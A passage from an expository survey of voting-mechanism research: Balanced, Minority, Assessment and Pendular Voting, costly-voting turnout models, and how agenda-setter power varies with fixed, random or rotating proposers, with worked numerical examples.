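| Minority Voting | 69% | 61% | 69% | 61% | 11.4 |
| Storable votes, one vote each | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 12.1 |
| Balanced Voting | 75% | 56% | 50% | 75% | 12.3 |

Minority Voting comes last because it takes votes away from winners without giving anyone more say over the decision they care about most. The other two rules improve on simple majority rule by letting the friends specialize. Under Balanced Voting, A, B and C gain if H is above 2, and D and E gain if h is below one third. The total is higher than under simple majority rule if H is above 1.33 + 2h.

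Balanced Voting is the same as the reduced version of storable votes, except that it also lets first-round losers vote in the second round. This helps voters with strong preferences, but those with weak preferences then share the second decision with more people. In a large enough group, total welfare rises, because a decision made by more voters pleases more people on average.

Balanced Voting also makes it easier to get strongly inclined people to vote on the direction. With storable votes, someone who expects everyone else to vote in the first round could save their vote and decide the second issue alone. To rule this out, H must be at least 1.7 among five people and 11.6 among 101. Under Balanced Voting, the first-round losers would also vote on the second issue, so an H above 1 is enough.

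In their 2015 paper, Gersbach and Wickramage conclude that Balanced Voting gives a higher total than simple majority rule, storable votes and Minority Voting if h is small, H is large and the group is big enough. They checked this numerically for groups of up to 1,000. They also state in the abstract that the outcome is a Pareto improvement on simple majority rule and Minority Voting, but their detailed results require a mix of strongly and weakly inclined people. If everyone is strongly inclined, simple majority rule is better, because nobody abstains to give the others more influence over the direction, and the winners still lose their second vote.

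In the abstract of the published version, *Balanced voting*, Gersbach and Wickramage (2021) make the more modest claim that they identify circumstances in which the rule performs well. In his 2022 survey, Gersbach again calls the rule superior to the other three, but only when stakes differ widely and the group is large enough.

The model also assumes that people who strongly favour a direction gain H from any variant of it, so the second vote cannot take away what they won in the first. Gersbach's example of a fundamental decision is whether to leave the European Union, followed by a choice between a customs union, a free-trade agreement and trade under World Trade Organization rules. Under Balanced Voting, people who voted to leave could not vote on that choice, so the defeated supporters of membership and the abstainers could pick the variant closest to staying. Many leave voters might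 then feel they had won very little. If they foresaw this, some would abstain from the first vote to keep their vote in the second, and the first vote would no longer show what they wanted.

### Unequal voting rights

Gersbach accepts that Minority Voting and Balanced Voting both face a serious objection of principle. The rules treat everyone alike before the first vote, but afterwards whether someone may vote again depends on how they voted and who won. This breaks the anonymity condition in May's theorem for the second decision, and citizens may find it unfair even if they would gain from the rule on average.

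The objection is stronger against Minority Voting than against Balanced Voting. Under Minority Voting, people who abstain in the first round also lose their second vote, so no one can be sure of keeping it. Under Balanced Voting, anyone can keep it by abstaining, so only people who vote on the direction in the first round risk losing their vote on the details in the second.

The objection is also stronger when the second group is small. If members know each other's preferences, strategic voting keeps the losing side close to half the committee. But in Gersbach and Wickramage's model, nobody knows the others' preferences and everyone votes honestly under Minority Voting. So if 90 of 100 people voted for the expressway, the other ten would decide on the airport for everybody.

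Gersbach and Wickramage suggest setting a minimum size for the second electorate and adding randomly chosen winners when the losing side is too small. Fahrenberger and Gersbach suggest something similar in the paper on long-term decisions, and also the option of using Minority Voting only when the size of the losing side falls within a set range. These remedies make it less likely that a handful of people decides for everyone. Most winners would still have no second vote, and the others would get one only by chance.

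Another remedy, proposed by Gersbach and Wickramage, is to adopt Balanced Voting only by unanimous vote, so that nobody loses a vote under a rule they opposed. This is realistic for five friends, who might make the same trade without any formal rule. D and E would leave the choice of country to the others, and A and B would then leave them the choice of tour. Fahrenberger (2009) analyses a similar exchange with possible uses in local politics. A minority that wants the first project gets it and gives up its votes on the second. Both sides may gain, so they may agree unanimously.

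Among millions of voters, somebody will always refuse to consent. Consent also fails when the same people lose every time, because the permanent majority has no selfish reason to give up its second vote.

Gersbach also suggests other ways to equalize voting rights. One is to give everyone the same number of votes to spread over a long series of issues. Anyone on the winning side would have to sit out the next issue, unless that issue was the last, so winners would have to wait to use their votes but would not lose them. For representative democracies, he suggests drawing a district in which a group that keeps losing has a majority, so that it can elect its own member of parliament. This takes nobody's vote away, but it works only if the group's members live near each other, and their representative can still lose every vote in parliament.

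Even if citizens accept the principle, one practical problem is secrecy, because anyone barred from voting in the second round must have voted for the winning side in the first. Gersbach and Wickramage suggest a single ballot on which people vote on the direction and also mark which variant they would prefer under each result. Officials would count the second part only for those entitled to it, so nobody would be seen staying away from a second vote.

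The second problem is that someone has to decide which questions are fundamental enough for Balanced Voting. Gersbach and Wickramage mention a special parliamentary committee or a test based on a question's constitutional rank. Whoever decides this also influences who may vote on what. A committee that can choose the order of the questions, for example, can influence which citizens have a say in the final decision. If the five friends chose the type of tour first and the country second, A and B would probably abstain from the first vote and D and E would vote in it.

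## A random group votes first: Assessment Voting and Pendular Voting

The rules described so far assume that everyone who may vote does, but many people stay at home. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2019), in *The Effect of Handicaps on Turnout for Large Electorates*, report that 56% of the US population voted in the 2016 presidential election and that average turnout in Swiss federal votes has dropped below 50%. If nonvoters' preferences differ from those of voters, simple majority rule can produce an outcome that most citizens don't want.

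### How a majority can lose when voting is costly

Voting takes time and effort. In the standard model of costly voting, each citizen gains 1 if their side wins, and going to vote costs them c, some fraction of that gain. Nobody votes out of duty. A single vote matters only if it breaks a tie or creates one, and in either case it raises the chance of winning by a half. People therefore vote only if

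½ × (chance of a tie without them + chance that their side is one vote behind) ≥ c.

Suppose 60,000 of a city's 100,000 voters want a new stadium, the other 40,000 oppose it, and voting costs each person 1% of what they gain if their side wins. In equilibrium, about 800 people from each side vote, which is 1.3% of the supporters and 2% of the opponents. Each side then wins half the time, even though 60% of voters want the stadium.

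If the same share of both sides voted, the opponents would usually trail. An opponent's vote would then be more likely to close a one-vote gap than a supporter's, so more opponents and fewer supporters would vote, until the expected number of votes was the same on both sides. Economists call this the underdog effect. Turnout doesn't depend on the size of the city either, so only about 1,600 people would vote even in a country of 5 million.

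The majority does even worse if the minority is more willing to vote. Suppose the effort of voting equals 10% of what a supporter gains by winning but 2% of what an opponent gains, because opponents either care five times as much or find voting five times as easy. In equilibrium no supporter votes, about three opponents do, and the opponents win 98% of the time. Nobody can tell from the vote count whether they won because they cared more or because they had more free time.

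The model's result of three voters in a city of 100,000 is plainly unrealistic. It depends on assuming that everyone on a side has the same cost of voting and that nobody votes out of duty. Gersbach and colleagues acknowledge that if some people's costs are close to zero, the majority wins more often, and in very large electorates almost always. The model is a better guide to who has more reason to vote than to how many will. Compulsory voting would remove the distortion, but everybody would then have to bear the cost of voting.

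### Assessment Voting

Gersbach (2015) proposed Assessment Voting as a way of dealing with citizens' initiatives, which are proposals that citizens put to a popular vote. It has five steps:

1. Officials draw a number of citizens at random. These people form the assessment group.
2. The members of the group vote for one of the two options or abstain. They cannot vote again later.
3. Officials publish the count.
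4. Everyone outside the group may now vote or abstain.
5. Officials add up the votes from both rounds. The option with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2021) analyse the rule in *The effect of handicaps on turnout for large electorates*. They define a handicap as a difference in votes that is added to the votes people go on to cast. Here the handicap is the lead from the group's vote. They find that a large handicap sharply reduces everyone's incentive to vote, while a small one has mixed effects.

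Suppose voting costs 10% of the gain from winning, and option A leads by 20 votes after the first round. A's supporters have little reason to vote, since they are already winning. A vote for B matters only if the other second-round votes for B outnumber those for A by exactly 19 or 20. This is most likely when about 20 of B's supporters are expected to turn out and none of A's. Even then, because turnout varies by chance, one more vote raises B's chance of winning by only about 9 percentage points, which is not worth a cost of 10%. Everyone on B's side can work this out, so nobody votes, and a single ballot cannot close a gap of 20.

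In general, if B is d votes behind, one vote can raise B's chance by at most about 1/√(2πd). Nobody votes once that falls below c, which happens when d exceeds about

1/(2πc²).

The formula includes neither the size of the electorate nor the share of people who prefer A. The necessary lead is about as large as the whole turnout in a one-round vote.

| Cost of voting, as a share of the gain | Lead that stops everyone else voting | Group needed if 52% prefer A | Group needed if 60% prefer A |
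|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 1,700 | 160 |
| 1% | 1,592 | 47,000 | 8,500 |
| 0.1% | 159,155 | 4 million | 800,000 |

The last two columns give the group size at which A reaches the necessary lead about 90% of the time, according to a normal approximation. Gersbach and colleagues use a more cautious bound, which gives larger groups. With 52.5% support and a cost of 10%, for instance, their bound gives 3,003 people, while the approximation gives about 1,200.

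A much smaller group is enough to identify the majority. If 52% of citizens prefer A, a random group of 100 favours A about 66% of the time, counting a tie as half. A group of 1,000 does so about 90% of the time, and a group of 10,000 fails about once in 30,000 draws. But when voting costs 1% of the gain, those 10,000 people give A a lead of about 400, well short of the 1,592 needed. Easier voting, for example online, therefore makes Assessment Voting harder to run, because more people outside the group find it worthwhile to challenge the result. If the group has to contain 4 million people, the rule is close to compulsory voting.

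### What the result needs

The members of the group have to vote. If they could stay at home, the underdog effect would return inside the group, and the group's count would tend towards a tie. The state can make voting compulsory for them, pay them slightly more than voting costs them, or give them half a day off work. Officials could also keep drawing names until enough people have voted, but this works only if willingness to vote is unrelated to which side a person supports.

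The group also has to be large enough to make the necessary lead very likely, because the outcome is hard to predict when the lead is smaller. Suppose A leads by 5 and voting costs 17% of the gain. In one equilibrium, nobody else votes and A wins. In another, about five of B's supporters vote, none of A's do, and A wins slightly less than half the time. In such a case a small lead can hurt the leading side by mobilizing its opponents, so members of the group may gain by voting against their own preference. They no longer have this incentive once everybody expects a decisive lead.

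In the model, Assessment Voting does better than both alternatives if both conditions hold. For example, with 5 million citizens, 52% of whom prefer A, and a voting cost of 1%, a random group of 53,000 reaches the necessary lead 99% of the time.

| Procedure | Who votes | Result | Total gain after voting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary vote | About 1,600 people | Each option wins half the time | 2.50 million |
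| Compulsory vote | Everyone | A wins | 2.55 million |
| Assessment Voting | 53,000 people | A wins almost always | 2.60 million |

The two rounds may be able to take place on the same day. Gersbach and colleagues point out that if people already know roughly how opinion divides, it is enough to announce that a group of a given size must vote. Everyone else can then foresee the lead in that group's vote and stay at home. Publishing the group's count matters when opinion is uncertain.

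### Unlucky samples and unequal influence

If the first group favors the minority's option by a large enough margin, the majority stays at home and does not correct the mistake. Suppose 52% prefer A and the rest prefer B, voting costs 10% of the gain, and the group has 1,000 members. In 79% of random draws of the group, A leads by at least 16 votes and wins without a second round. In 17%, neither option has such a lead, and the outcome is hard to predict. In the remaining 4%, B leads by at least 16 votes and wins, because A's supporters stay at home just as B's do when A has such a lead.

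In a large city, a few dozen of A's tens of thousands of supporters could reverse that result. They stay away because each acts alone, but a party that was 20 votes behind would surely call on its members to vote. The other party would do the same, and the second round would become an ordinary campaign in which one side had a small head start. A group of 10,000 is a better safeguard, since A would then miss the 16-vote lead only about once in 17,000 draws. When opinion is split so evenly that even a large group may choose wrongly, the mistake does little harm overall, because nearly as many people gain from it as lose.

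Early and late ballots have the same weight, and anyone outside the group can still vote, but in practice the group decides. According to an earlier version of the analysis, *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada 2017), its members have considerable power, and citizens will distrust the procedure unless they know that the draw is random and the group is large enough to represent them. Computer scientists have designed methods for checking such a draw. A small group whose members outsiders can identify is also easier to bribe than a whole electorate.

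The usual defence of letting a random group vote first is that everyone has the same chance of being drawn. The 2019 paper offers a better one for countries that vote often. Swiss citizens voted on ten federal initiatives in 2018, on four dates. Officials could have divided the citizens at random into ten groups and let each group vote first on a different initiative. Over the year, everyone would have had the same influence and nine fewer questions to study.

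Assessment Voting does not protect a minority that stands to lose a great deal. In the model everybody has the same stake, so what most people want is also best in total. Suppose instead that 52% of citizens would gain 1 each from a proposal, the other 48% would lose 5 each, and voting costs everyone 0.1. Voting then costs the opponents only 2% of their stake, and by the formula it takes a lead of 398 instead of 16 to keep them from voting. A first group of 1,000 typically gives the proposal a lead of about 40, so the opponents may still turn out and stop it, which would be better for the citizens in total. A first group of 20,000 typically gives it a lead of 800, and the opponents stay at home. A larger first group therefore makes the majority more certain to win, even when the proposal does more harm than good in total.

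### People who always vote

The weakest part of the analysis is the prediction that nobody will turn out in the second round, because millions of people vote in national elections although one vote almost never decides them. *Altruism and Voting* (Evren, 2012) shows that turnout can be substantial in electorates of any size if some voters care about others and nobody knows exactly how many such voters support each candidate.

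Gersbach and colleagues also consider the case where some people always vote. If these people are numerous and representative of the public, an ordinary voluntary vote already produces the result the majority wants, and Assessment Voting only adds the cost of making the random group vote. If the people who always vote are split about evenly while the public as a whole prefers A, either side is again about equally likely to win an ordinary vote, and Assessment Voting does better provided that the random group is somewhat larger.

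In a third, less favourable case, the regular voters are unrepresentative and a small group can't compensate for it. Suppose 2 million of the 5 million citizens always vote, and 51% of those prefer B, although 52% of all citizens prefer A. In an ordinary vote, B wins by 40,000. A group of 53,000 gives A a lead of about 2,100, which the regular voters easily overturn in the second round. The group would need about 830,000 members to cancel B's lead among regular voters.

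The same analysis applies to any rule that requires one side to win by a wide margin, including flexible thresholds. If a change needs 60% of the votes and at least 10,000 people must take part, its supporters must win by at least 2,000 votes. With a voting cost of 1%, that is more than 1,592, so it could keep every supporter at home, however many there are. A threshold calculated on the assumption that everyone votes can therefore protect the status quo far more than its designers intended. People who always vote weaken this effect too.

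### Learning from the first round

A published first result can also change people's preferences or their willingness to vote. *Repeat Voting* (Hart, 2017) proposes holding two identical rounds about two weeks apart, letting everyone vote in both, and adding up all the votes. Hart expects turnout to rise, because people who thought the outcome was certain will see that it is not. One of his examples is a petition for a second Brexit referendum if the result was close and turnout low. It had 22 signatures before the vote and more than 2 million two days after the result.

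Hart thus expects an unwelcome result to bring people out to vote, while in the costly-voting model a clear result keeps them at home. Both can be true, the former for close results and the latter for lopsided ones. Gersbach and colleagues doubt that adding up two referendums would generally make the outcome less random. Hart also acknowledges that a second round costs money, that some people may skip the first round, and that strongly committed voters may dominate it and set off a bandwagon.

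*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes the first round just a poll. Everyone votes twice, and only the second vote counts. The procedure is meant for questions on which people's preferences depend on a fact that nobody knows for certain. One example is a community deciding whether to adopt strict rules during a pandemic. A quarter of the voters want the rules in any case, 30% never want them, and 45% want them only if the disease is dangerous. Each person receives a hint about whether it is. If the disease is dangerous, 80% of people get a hint that it is dangerous, but if it is not, 60% still get that hint.

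Suppose those 45% vote according to their hints. The rules get 25 + 0.8 × 45 = 61% of the votes if the disease is dangerous and 25 + 0.6 × 45 = 52% if it is not, so a single vote adopts them either way. If the first vote is instead a poll, people who know how common false alarms are can tell from a result of 61% that the disease is dangerous and from 52% that it is not. The rules then get 70% in the second vote if the disease is dangerous and 25% if it isn't.

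Han and colleagues prove that with two rounds and many voters, if no group of voters wants to change its votes, the result almost always matches what the majority would choose if it knew the facts. In a single round, people often have reason to vote against their own hint, because each vote matters only in a tie, and if the disease were dangerous, hints of danger would be far too common for a tie. In simulations with biased hints, AI programs that ran on a reasoning model reached the right decision more often with two rounds. Neither the proof nor the simulations account for the cost of voting twice.

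Assessment Voting can go wrong in this situation. If the disease is harmless and a first group of 10,000 people vote according to their hints, 52% vote for the rules, a lead of 400 votes. Everyone else learns from the published count that the disease is harmless, and 75% of them oppose the rules. But at a voting cost of 10%, a lead of 16 votes is enough to keep them at home, so the rules take effect. Repeat Voting would reject the rules if everyone voted twice, since support of 52% in the first round and 25% in the second averages 38.5%.

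In his 2024 survey, Gersbach hopes that members of an assessment group would inform themselves better than ordinary voters, because their votes are likely to be decisive. Paid time off and a social norm that members study the question could help. He adds that nobody has yet tested these ideas in a suitable model.

### Pendular Voting

Under Assessment Voting, people can learn from the first round but cannot change the proposal. Pendular Voting lets them. Britz and Gersbach (2021), in *Pendular Voting*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

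1. An agenda setter proposes a replacement for the status quo.
2. A random group of citizens votes on the proposal, and officials publish the result.
3. Depending on the result, a third option joins the other two. It is either closer to the status quo than the proposal or further away.
4. All citizens vote on each pair of options. An option that beats both others wins.

An invented example shows how this can restrain a proposer. A town spends 2 million a year on parks. Its residents' favourite amounts are spread evenly from 0 to 8 million, so the middle voter's favourite is 4 million. Everyone prefers the option closer to their favourite. An agenda setter who wants as much spending as possible can propose 5.9 million. Everyone whose favourite is above 3.95 million, halfway between the two options, votes yes, and the proposal passes with 50.6% of the vote.

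Under Pendular Voting, the random group splits about evenly, which suggests that the middle voter is close to the halfway point. Officials who know how widely the favourites are spread, but not where they are centred, can calculate the middle voter's favourite as

halfway point + 8 × (yes share − 50%) = 3.95 + 8 × 0.6% ≈ 4 million.

The third option is then 4 million, and it beats both 2 million and 5.9 million with about 62% of the votes. If the agenda setter had proposed only 3 million, 69% of the group would have voted yes. The same formula would then give 2.5 + 8 × 18.75% = 4 million, which is further from the status quo than the proposal, and it would win again. With a group of 1,000, chance would typically shift the third option by about 0.13 million.

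Gersbach (2025) concludes in the abstract of the later version of *On Pendular Voting* that the outcome can be closer to the middle voter's wishes than under standard procedures, even with a selfish agenda setter. This holds for policies that can be placed on a single line, such as an amount of money. The middle voter's favourite amount need not be the best for all citizens taken together. Pendular Voting also does not save voting costs, since all citizens vote in the last step.

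### Cycles and manipulation

The pairwise votes may end in a cycle, so the procedure needs a default, which differs between versions of the paper. In the version cited above, the middle of the three options wins. In a version listed in April 2025 in New Economics Papers' *nep-cdm* (2025), a bulletin of new research, the counterproposal wins.

The difference matters when the counterproposal is the most drastic option. Suppose the options are 2, 3 and 4 million, and 4 million is the counterproposal. Of 100 voters, 30 want 2 million, 40 want 3 million but prefer 4 to 2, and 30 want 4 million. If everyone votes honestly, 3 million beats each of the others by 70 to 30. If the 30 who want 4 million instead vote for 2 over 3, then 2 beats 3 by 60 to 40, 3 still beats 4, and 4 still beats 2. This is a cycle, so the default wins. If the default is the counterproposal, the 30 get their 4 million. If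 it is the middle option, they get 3 million, the same as if they had voted honestly. As long as voters' preferences follow the line, no group can gain from dishonest pairwise votes under the middle default.

A genuine cycle can arise only if some voters' preferences do not follow the line. On Brexit, some might have ranked no deal first, remaining second and a deal last, because they saw a negotiated exit as the worst of both. If a third of voters thought so, another third ranked remaining first, a deal second and no deal last, and the final third ranked a deal first, no deal second and remaining last, then majorities would prefer remaining to a deal, a deal to no deal, and no deal to remaining. The middle default would select the deal, although two thirds of the voters would rather have remained.

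The first vote is easier to manipulate, since members of the group may vote to influence where the third option is placed. In 2021 Britz and Gersbach described manipulation as limited or absent. In 2025 Gersbach claimed, more precisely, that manipulation can occur only in the first stage and does not affect the final outcome.

In the parks example, manipulation is harmless only if the officials predict it correctly. When the proposal is 3 million, people whose favourites lie between 2.5 and 3.5 million prefer 3 million to the 4 million that the formula would produce. If they all vote no in the first round, the yes share falls from 69% to 56%, the formula gives 3 million, and that amount wins. Officials who foresee this can adjust the formula to treat 56% as a sign that the middle voter wants 4 million, and propose that amount.

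### Who writes the third option

Gersbach's main argument for Pendular Voting is that if an extreme proposal does well in the first round, a moderate majority will take notice and have a moderate option to vote for. His 2022 survey applies this to Switzerland, where 100,000 signatures can force a vote on changing the constitution. Digital tools make signatures cheap to collect, and a well-organized minority with extreme views may win while a moderate majority pays little attention. The Brexit referendum offered only "leave" and "remain", and Gersbach thinks Pendular Voting might have put a workable form of Brexit on the ballot early on. The moderate majority still has to turn out in the last vote.

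The Swiss parliament may already answer an initiative with its own counterproposal, but it does not have to, and no random group votes first. Gersbach would prefer an algorithm to choose the third option, so that it depends on the first result and not on the wishes of a new agenda setter. This works for an amount of money but not for a treaty or a constitutional article, which settles many things at once. For these he suggests an expert commission, either elected by citizens or appointed by parliament and then shielded from political influence, as a central bank is.

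Such a commission would have a good deal of power. If the agenda setter in the parks example proposes 5.9 million, any third option between 2.1 and 5.9 million beats both the status quo and the proposal, so the commission can get anything from 2.2 million to 5.8 million, depending on whether it wants low or high spending. A moderate first proposal limits this power. If the proposal is 3 million, the commission can get only amounts between 3 and 5 million.

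## Agenda power and what rotating the proposer does

Under all of these rules, somebody still decides what people vote on, whether a citizen drawn by lot, a government or an expert commission. How much power this gives them depends on what happens if the proposal fails, whether anyone can make another proposal afterwards, and how far ahead voters think.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of agenda power in 1978. One person makes a single proposal, and the voters either accept it or keep the status quo. Suppose the policy is an amount of money, and everyone prefers the option closer to their favourite. The status quo is 0, the middle voter wants 4 and the proposer wants 10. The middle voter likes 8 as much as 0 and prefers anything in between. Everyone who wants more than 4 prefers 8 to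 0, so the proposer can pass 8 if indifferent voters vote yes. The middle voter gains nothing from the change.

The proposer's power depends on how bad the status quo is for the middle voter:

| Status quo | Most the middle voter will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6, because the proposer makes no proposal |

In the last case a majority would prefer 4, but only the proposer could put it to a vote. In the first case, a worse status quo helps the proposer. A school board can therefore ask for a larger budget if rejection would close the schools than if rejection would only freeze spending at last year's level.

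### Taking turns

If a second proposer, who wants 2, gets a turn after 8 has passed, 2 will pass because the middle voter prefers it to 8. If the order is reversed, 2 passes first and the proposer who wants 10 can then raise it to 6. Either way, the last proposer has the advantage. If the two keep taking turns, the policy swings between 2 and 6 as long as neither proposes 4.

The voters in this example are myopic, meaning that they compare each proposal with the current policy and ignore what may come next. Suppose instead that they look ahead, that there are two rounds, and that only the final policy takes effect. The proposer who wants 10 goes first and knows that the second proposer would move a policy of either 0 or 8 to 2. The first proposer prefers 4 to 2 and therefore proposes 4. It passes, and the second proposer cannot get a majority to change it.

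The reverse order also ends at 4. If the status quo of 0 survived the first round, the proposer who wants 10 would move it to 8, so the proposer who wants 2 settles for 4. Rotation therefore protects the middle voter here, but only because the proposers are on opposite sides of that voter. If both wanted 10, the result would still be 8.

### Choosing the order of the votes

When a policy settles several quantities, usually no option beats all others the way 4 does. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that whoever sets the order of the votes can then lead the voters from any policy to any other in a finite number of steps. His theorem assumes majority voting, myopic voters and a list of proposals fixed in advance, each of which faces the winner of the previous vote.

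For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have split their 60 francs equally, and two votes can still overturn the split. The chair of their meeting has no vote but wants the money, and puts three proposals to them:

| Division | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Chair | Myopic voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 21 | 21 | 0 | 18 | Ann and Ben |
| Second proposal | 22 | 0 | 1 | 37 | Ann and Cleo |
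| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 57 | Ben and Cleo |

Two people gain a franc in every vote, and together the three end up with 3 francs instead of 60.

Voters who look ahead would stop this. Ann and Ben accept the first proposal but refuse the second, because they can see that the third would then pass, so the chair gets only 18. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that, with such voters, a chair with a fixed list can reach only policies that the status quo does not cover. One policy covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every policy that beats it also beats the other.

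The equal split covers the division that gives the chair 57, but not the one that gives the chair 37. To get the 37, the chair puts the second proposal (22, 0 and 1) to a vote before the first (21, 21 and 0). Cleo votes for the second proposal because the next vote will leave her with nothing if she helps to defeat it. Ann votes for it too.

### A chair who adapts to each vote

Real chairs seldom have to fix a list of proposals in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. Everyone looks ahead and knows how many rounds there will be. The chair gains flexibility but can no longer credibly make threats that they would not want to carry out.

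In the example, flexibility brings the chair back to 57 francs. Suppose a split of 21, 21 and 0 for Ann, Ben and Cleo has passed, and the chair now proposes 22, 0 and 1. If Ann and Ben defeat it, the chair can propose it again in the last round, when Ann and Cleo will accept it because nothing comes afterwards. Ben will then get nothing. If he votes yes now, the last proposal will be 0, 1 and 2, and he will get 1. Ben and Cleo therefore pass 22, 0 and 1.

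The same reasoning applies to the first vote, where people vote against their immediate interests. The first proposal gives Cleo nothing, but she votes for it because she will end up with 2 francs instead of 1. Ann would gain a franc from it but votes no, because she expects to lose everything if it passes.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, a chair gets their favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable". A problem is manipulable if, for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is another that both the chair and a majority strictly prefer. Choosing a single amount of money does not meet this condition, because no majority prefers another amount to the middle voter's favourite. The condition almost always holds when voters decide on three or more quantities and each prefers whatever is closest to their own favourite.

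This result also holds whenever the proposal can include payments to individuals. Three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule. A higher threshold does not prevent this unless it gives somebody a veto, and the chair never needs more rounds than there are voters. Flexible thresholds below unanimity are therefore a weak defence against a chair who can propose repeatedly and hand out money. The chair also has a reason to add unrelated matters to a vote on a single amount, even matters that everyone regards as settled, because the chair may be able to manipulate the larger package.

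The result depends on a deadline. Ann accepts 22 francs in the last round because nobody can take them away afterwards. If another vote could always follow, she would expect to lose them and might refuse. *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) models a committee that keeps amending its default until proposers cannot or will not change it. Ali and colleagues explain that in models like this, the constant possibility of reopening the matter severely limits the chair's power. They conclude that a chair prefers a moderate number of rounds to a single round or unlimited debate, and so has a reason to invent a deadline.

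### Several proposers in a known order

A natural response is to let other people propose as well. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002) study a group of at least five in which people make proposals in a preset order. The group votes on each proposal immediately, and a proposal that passes becomes the new status quo. The status quo after the last round takes effect. Everybody looks ahead and votes as though their own vote were decisive. The main model has a finite number of possible policies, and nobody is indifferent between any two of them.

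They show that the outcome is always Pareto efficient, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. They also show that a Condorcet winner is chosen where one exists. When the vote is about who gets what, there is usually no such winner, and the last proposer is effectively a dictator under a variety of conditions, most notably that enough people get to make proposals.

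An invented example shows why more proposers can make matters worse. Five districts each want a bridge. A bridge is worth 9 to its own district and costs all five districts 2 each, so each bridge costs the group 1 more than it is worth. Nothing is built yet, and only the Centre district may make a proposal. A proposal for its own bridge alone would fail, because the other four districts would each pay 2 and get nothing. Centre therefore adds bridges for East and West, which are slightly cheaper than those for North and South. Each of these three districts gains 3, while North and South lose 6 each.

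Suppose North makes a proposal before Centre does. North cannot secure a bridge of its own, because Centre would replace the plan in the last round. North's best option is to propose only Centre's bridge. North, South and Centre vote for it, since they know three bridges will follow if it fails.

| | Centre | East and West | North and South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Centre proposes | 3 | 3 each | −6 each | −3 |
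| North proposes before Centre | 7 | −2 each | −2 each | −1 |

The extra turn reduces the waste but more than doubles Centre's gain. A majority approved the plan, but every other district is worse off than if nobody had built anything. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that reforms meant to include more people, such as a guaranteed right to be heard, can concentrate power by accident.

### A new lottery in every round

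In David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model, a lottery picks the proposer in each round, and the first proposal to pass ends the process. If a proposal fails, the members hold another lottery, and the money they are dividing may lose some value in the meantime.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo divide 60 francs this way, with no chair. Before any lottery, each can expect 20 francs, because the procedure treats them alike. If Ann wins the lottery, she needs one more vote. She offers Ben 20, which he accepts because he can expect the same from another round. Ann keeps 40 and gives Cleo nothing. She doesn't need Cleo's vote, so the winning coalition is as small as possible. The proposer's premium is the 20 francs Ann gets above an equal share.

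| Members | Votes needed, including the proposer's | Paid to each supporter | Kept by the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 101 | 51 | 0.59 | 30.30 |

In a large group the proposer keeps about half the money, and nearly half the members get nothing. If the money loses a tenth of its value each round, supporters accept less, and the proposer in the group of three keeps 42. If waiting cost nothing, Ann would have to pay Ben and Cleo 20 each under unanimity, and her premium would disappear.

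These figures assume that people do not reward or punish each other for what happened in earlier rounds. If patient members of a group of five or more do reward or punish each other in this way, almost any division is possible. The result also depends on nobody knowing who will propose next.

To see why, replace the lottery with a known order of Ann, then Ben, then Cleo, after which the money is lost. In the last round, Cleo would offer Ann 1 franc and keep 59, so in the second round Ben can win Ann's vote with 2 francs and leave Cleo nothing. Ann therefore offers Cleo 1 franc in the first round and keeps 59, and the two of them outvote Ben. Ali, Bernheim and Fan showed in 2019 that even modest predictability about future bargaining power can give the first proposer everything.

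When the order of proposers is known in advance, it favours the first proposer if approval is final, and the last if later proposers can replace what has passed. Changing only the order moves the advantage to a different person.

### Equal agenda rights in Gersbach's work

In *Designing Democracy*, Gersbach (2005) considers agenda rules alongside voting rules. Two of his main examples, flexible thresholds and the rule that the state may tax only members of the winning majority, limit what a proposer can gain without changing who proposes. His formal models treat equal agenda rights as a lottery. In *Redesigning Democracy*, Gersbach (2017) lists the conditions that any such procedure must meet. Everyone must have the same chance to make a proposal, be free to decline it, and be able to vote. Votes may only be yes, no or abstain, and the decision rule must treat voters alike. In a parliament,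 representatives may propose on citizens' behalf.

A fixed rotation gives everyone a turn to propose, but not an equal chance of proposing on a particular question. It meets the first condition for each question only if a lottery decides the order.

A lottery among applicants also attracts people who want to prevent a proposal. Gersbach (2002), in *Democratic Mechanisms*, points out that opponents of a good public project gain from writing the proposal themselves, because they can offer something that nobody will accept. Suppose 60% of citizens would gain from a project, the rest would lose, and everyone applies. An opponent then wins the lottery 40% of the time, in which case the project fails in his model. If there were a new lottery every year instead, the project would wait eight months on average, with a 6.4% chance of waiting at least three years.

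Gersbach (2025) divides agenda power differently, in a procedure he calls Propose or Vote. Each member first chooses whether to apply to make a proposal or to vote later. A lottery then selects two proposals, and the members who kept their vote choose between them by majority. With suitable default options, the procedure can select the Condorcet winner, if one exists, in a single round of voting. He also explores ways to make this the only equilibrium outcome.

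The contest between two proposals removes part of the proposer's advantage in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The middle voter accepted 8 over the status quo of 0 only because nobody had proposed anything better. A rival proposal of 5 would have beaten 8. Proposers also give up their vote, which is a real loss for anyone whose proposal is likely to fail. The same procedure could be used for elections, with people choosing between standing for office and voting.

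### Fixed, random and rotating proposers compared

The three ways of choosing a proposer differ most when a group divides money and voters look ahead:

| | Same proposer throughout | New lottery for each proposal | Known rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Near total if the proposer has enough rounds and can hand out money | About half the money in a large group, if approval is final | Near total for the first or the last proposer |
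| Stability | High while the same person controls the agenda | High if approval is final, low if the next winner can reopen the matter | Policy can swing with each turn |
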